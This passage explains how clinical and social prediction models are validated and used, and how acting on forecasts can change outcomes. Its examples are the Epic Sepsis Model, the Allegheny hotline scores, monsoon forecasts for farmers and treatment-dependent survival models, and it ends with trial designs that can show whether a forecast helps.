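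NICE withdrew its recommendation of the Framingham score in 2010. British guidelines now count a risk of 10 percent as high, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024). The paper uses net benefit to compare QR4, a successor to QRISK2, with an earlier version and with treating everyone or no one.

### Clinical systems in use

Hospitals sometimes adopt a prediction system before anyone but its developer has tested it. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was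 0.63, far below the developer's figure, and its calibration was poor.

At the cut-off studied, the system would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It would have caught 843 sepsis cases, about one for every eight stays with an alert, and missed 1,709, or 67 percent. By net benefit, responding to these alerts is the best policy only for a hospital whose threshold for acting is between about 5 and 12 percent. Below that range, treating every patient as a possible sepsis case is better, and above it, ignoring the alerts is better. Even within the range, many alerts would have given doctors no new information, because only 183 of the 843 cases caught were patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

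A model's measured calibration depends on how the outcome is defined, and some of the gap between these results and the developer's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the university's health policy institute. One of the researchers said there that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

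*Segmental Glomerulosclerosis Subclassification in the Oxford Classification System* (2026) reports a similar problem with an international risk tool for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. For the patients at highest risk, the tool's average five-year forecast was 48.1 percent, which was much too high. A revised model that also used a detail from the kidney biopsy gave these patients an average of 33.4 percent, close to the observed rate. At thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, the original tool had a negative net benefit, so treating no one as high-risk would have been better than using it. This matches Van Calster and Vickers's simulations, in which forecasts that were too high had a negative net benefit at thresholds above the overall event rate.

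Many published evaluations omit the figures needed to detect such harm. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026) covers scores, machine learning and language models for appendicitis in children. It reports that most researchers rely on the AUC and that few assess calibration or net benefit.

Forecasts that are accurate at one hospital or in one year may be wrong at another hospital or in a later year. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility clinics in Europe, where doctors now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them. This can change how often treatment succeeds and so make older forecasts wrong. The direction of the error is also hard to guess. They describe a model for coronary artery disease based on chest-pain patients, 31 percent of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's forecasts were too high overall and too extreme, even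 though 44 percent of such patients there had the disease. They also cite a suggestion that checking a calibration curve properly takes at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it.

### What call workers did with wrong scores

A validation study measures what would happen if staff followed a score, but in practice staff may notice that something is wrong and overrule the score. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this, reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020).

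Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score comes from two models, which estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home and the chance of another report. Workers see the highest score for any child in the household. If the removal score is 18 or more, the system marks the call for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to reject it.

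For a time, database errors entered zeros for some of the information about families, so some scores were wrong, usually by a little. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. They studied 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, excluding those that workers had no choice about.

The workers did use the scores. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different calls. The share they investigated among calls that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores rose from 58 to 71 percent.

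They also overrode the scores more often when the scores were wrong. They rejected 34 percent of all calls marked mandatory, and 43 percent of those marked mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose score was too low and only about 30 percent of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and clearly discounted them only at the top of the scale.

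De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff can catch a system's errors if they are free to overrule it. But this pattern could have arisen without anyone noticing an error. The workers had heard the call and could still see the correct records, so even someone who paid little attention to the score would have investigated more of the families whose score was too low. Workers probably combined the score with their own reading of the case, which would have offset some errors even if they didn't notice them.

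The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They came from later records, which sometimes differed because staff had learned more about the family, such as who the alleged abuser was. If an investigation led to a higher recalculated score, the case would look like an error the worker had caught. The researchers think such changes had little effect. They also found that, among visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low but to only 15 percent of the rest, which suggests the hotline workers were responding to real need.

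The mistaken labels may still have caused harm. Workers investigated 57 percent of the calls mistakenly marked mandatory, compared with 45 percent of all calls. The study can't show how many of the mislabeled calls they would have investigated without the label. The workers in the study had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might check the records less carefully.

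These scores are ranks, not probabilities, so the fault wasn't strictly miscalibration. The case still helps explain why participants in the photo experiments did so little to correct an AI's confidence. They had only the photo and the AI's answer, while the hotline workers had a separate source of information that was often right when the score was wrong.

### Forecasts that contradict what people expect

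A person's response to a forecast also depends on what they believed before seeing it. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, tested this in India, where about 70 percent of rain falls during the monsoon and farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when it will start. They randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. Farmers in one group received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival four to six weeks in advance, those in another received insurance whose payouts depended on when the monsoon arrived, and the rest received neither.

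Farmers disagree widely about when the monsoon will start, according to a summary of the trial by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC, 2025). The same forecast can therefore be good news for one farmer and bad news for another. If the monsoon is forecast for 20 June, a farmer who expected it on 10 June learns that the growing season will be shorter than planned and should plant less, while one who expected it on 30 June should plant more. These responses could cancel out in an average over all farmers, making the forecast seem to have had no effect.

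The researchers therefore asked farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted much less land and spent less on some inputs, such as seed or fertiliser. They changed their plans in the direction that a Bayesian would. The forecast was accurate, however, so the trial doesn't show how quickly farmers would stop trusting a miscalibrated one.

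### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

The simple form of the theory of best response assumes that the forecast outcome doesn't depend on what the decision-maker does. This was true of the monsoon, which arrived on the same day however many acres the farmers planted. But doctors usually act to change what happens, so in medicine the outcome may depend on what the doctor does.

Suppose a hospital gives every patient with a severe lung disease an intensive treatment. A model trained on its records forecasts a 60 percent chance of survival for one group of patients and 20 percent for another. Both forecasts are calibrated. The records contain no untreated patients, so nobody knows what either group's chance of survival would be without the treatment.

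| Group | Patients | Forecast of survival | Survivors if treated | Survivors if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better outlook | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 50 |
| Worse outlook | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 |

The treatment is expensive and unpleasant, so the hospital decides to stop giving it to patients with less than a 25 percent chance of survival. It then goes as follows:

1. The second group no longer gets the treatment, and only 5 of its patients survive instead of 20. Total survivors fall from 80 to 65.
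2. The difference between the groups grows, so the model's AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.81. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better than ever.
3. The forecast of 0.20 is now too high, since 5 percent of the group survive. If the hospital recalibrates the model, the forecast becomes 0.05, which is calibrated and seems to confirm that treatment would have been futile.

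The 0.20 was the patients' chance of survival with treatment, and the mistake was to read it as their chance whatever the hospital did. The decision depends on how much treatment raises the chance of survival, which is 15 percentage points for this group and only 10 for the other. Even if the hospital could treat only 100 patients, it should choose those with the worse outlook, because 70 patients would then survive instead of 65.

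*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival a machine that adds oxygen to their blood. People who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that limit. If the machines later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it would no longer be using the machines on these patients.

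*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a patient in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the prediction whether or not it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that learning from the outcome is a problem even when the prediction was correct. The record is the same whether the patient would have died anyway or would have recovered.

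### Why accuracy after deployment doesn't show benefit

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. Their own example is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. Those with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that reserves treatment for patients with the best outlook will exclude them, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

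If there are two groups of patients, and doctors who used to treat either everyone or no one now treat only the group with the higher forecast, then treatment changes for just one group. Any change in the AUC therefore comes from that group. Whether a rise in the AUC is good news depends on the old policy and on what the model predicts.

| What the model predicts | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
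|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The lung patients belong in the first row. The last row covers a common situation in which doctors start treating people at high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the model seems to have become worse at predicting who will have one. A hospital that switched the model off for that reason would be removing something that helped.

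In an earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain poor results such as those for the Epic Sepsis Model. Successful responses might make some alerts look false, but they can't explain the 1,709 cases of sepsis without an alert.

Suppose a model is calibrated before doctors start using it and remains calibrated afterwards. Then the rate of the outcome in each group matched the forecast both before and after, so it hasn't changed. The change in a group's rate is the change in its treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment, so one of these must be zero. Either the doctors treat the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that made no difference to the outcome.

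The paper concludes that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. That is too strong if anything besides the outcome matters. If a hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients it didn't help, the survival rate would stay the same and patients would have fewer side effects. But the theorem shows that good calibration after deployment can't be evidence of better outcomes. If the hospital has recalibrated the model in the meantime, good calibration can't rule out harm either, as the example of the lung patients shows.

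Routine recalibration can also undo the benefit of a treatment. Suppose patients have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack without treatment, doctors treat anyone above 20 percent, and the drug reduces these patients' risk to 18 percent. The 30 percent forecast now seems too high. If the hospital replaces it with the observed 18 percent, doctors will stop treating the patients the drug was protecting. The recalibration methods described earlier are safe only if treatment doesn't affect the recorded outcome, or if the hospital estimates what the risk would be without treatment.

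This effect may have slightly influenced the Framingham results. Collins and Altman left out people who were already taking statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, but some patients would have started taking them during the study. If patients with high scores were more likely to start, the score would seem to overestimate risk more than it did.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say it is overstated and misleading to call risk models that ignore cause and effect futile at best and harmful at worst. They point out that such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not to show what would change it.

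When doctors know from trials how well a treatment works, an estimate of a patient's risk is often enough to decide whether to use it. Vickers and colleagues consider a drug that prevents 10 percent of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of people. The drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If it prevented 20 percent of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5 percent. This approach works because people at higher risk gain more from the drug, and it requires a forecast of the risk without treatment. In the lung and radiotherapy examples, the model instead predicts survival with treatment, and the patients with the worst forecasts gain the most from treatment.

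### Forecasting the result of each action

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) develops a general theory of predictions that change outcomes. Its first example is the early-warning systems that American schools use to identify students who may not graduate. If a school helps a student with a poor forecast and the student graduates, the forecast looks wrong, even though it led to the result the school wanted. The paper distinguishes two goals, *forecasting* outcomes accurately and *steering* people towards good ones.

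Making forecasts more accurate can conflict with keeping patients alive. At the hospital with the lung patients, the average squared error of calibrated forecasts is 0.20 when everyone gets the treatment and 0.14 when the second group doesn't, because untreated patients in that group are almost certain to die, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. A system that chose treatments to make its own forecasts accurate would therefore withhold treatment from the second group.

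Kim and Perdomo propose predicting a separate probability for each action. For a patient with the worse outlook, the model would forecast a 20 percent chance of survival with treatment and 5 percent without it. The decision maker can then compare the expected utilities of the two actions, so best response makes sense again.

The true probabilities may be too complicated to learn, but the model doesn't have to match them exactly. Kim and Perdomo prove that for any set of goals and any set of simple decision rules, there is a fairly simple model that lets people with any of those goals do almost as well as they would with the best of those rules. The same model can serve both someone who wants accurate forecasts and someone who wants more students to graduate.

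Their algorithm learns such a model from cases where the action was assigned at random. If a school helps only the students who seem to need it most, it can't tell from its records how they would have done without help. Random assignment solves this, but few hospitals could randomly assign a treatment that doctors already believe in. The theory also assumes that decisions affect only the outcome and not who the people are or how they present themselves, so it would not cover applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score.

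### Which studies can show that a forecast helps

A test on past records can show whether forecasts were calibrated and what their net benefit would have been. But the net benefit calculation assumes a value for treating a true positive, and it assumes that doctors will follow the forecasts. The radiologists who gained nothing on average from an accurate AI show that the second assumption can fail.

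A comparison of outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a system reflects what staff actually do, but also anything else that changed at the time, such as new drugs, new policies or a different mix of patients. After Allegheny County introduced its score, for example, the share of investigated families whom social workers accepted for services rose from 18 to 21 percent, but the score may not have been the cause.

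Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers choose at random which doctors or clinics get the forecasts, then compare the average outcomes of all their patients. These outcomes include the effects of wrong forecasts, good forecasts that doctors ignored, and any changes in treatment that the forecasts caused. Randomising whole clinics also prevents doctors from seeing forecasts for only some patients and applying what they learn to the others. The monsoon trial used this design, with villages in place of clinics.

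A trial that measures only the final outcome may leave researchers unsure why a system failed. If patients do no better with the forecasts, the forecasts may have been wrong, the doctors may not have followed them, or the treatment may not have worked. Researchers can distinguish these explanations if they also record the forecasts and the doctors' decisions. In the monsoon trial, researchers also needed the farmers' earlier expectations to know which way the forecast should have changed each farmer's plans.

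Trials are slow, and a system may change before one is finished. When a trial isn't possible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies, and they recommend building models that predict the effect of treatment. They also note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI has focused on predictive performance. A hospital that follows this guidance should also track who gets treatment and how each group of patients fares, because the model for the lung patients would have passed an AUC check while 15 more of those patients died.
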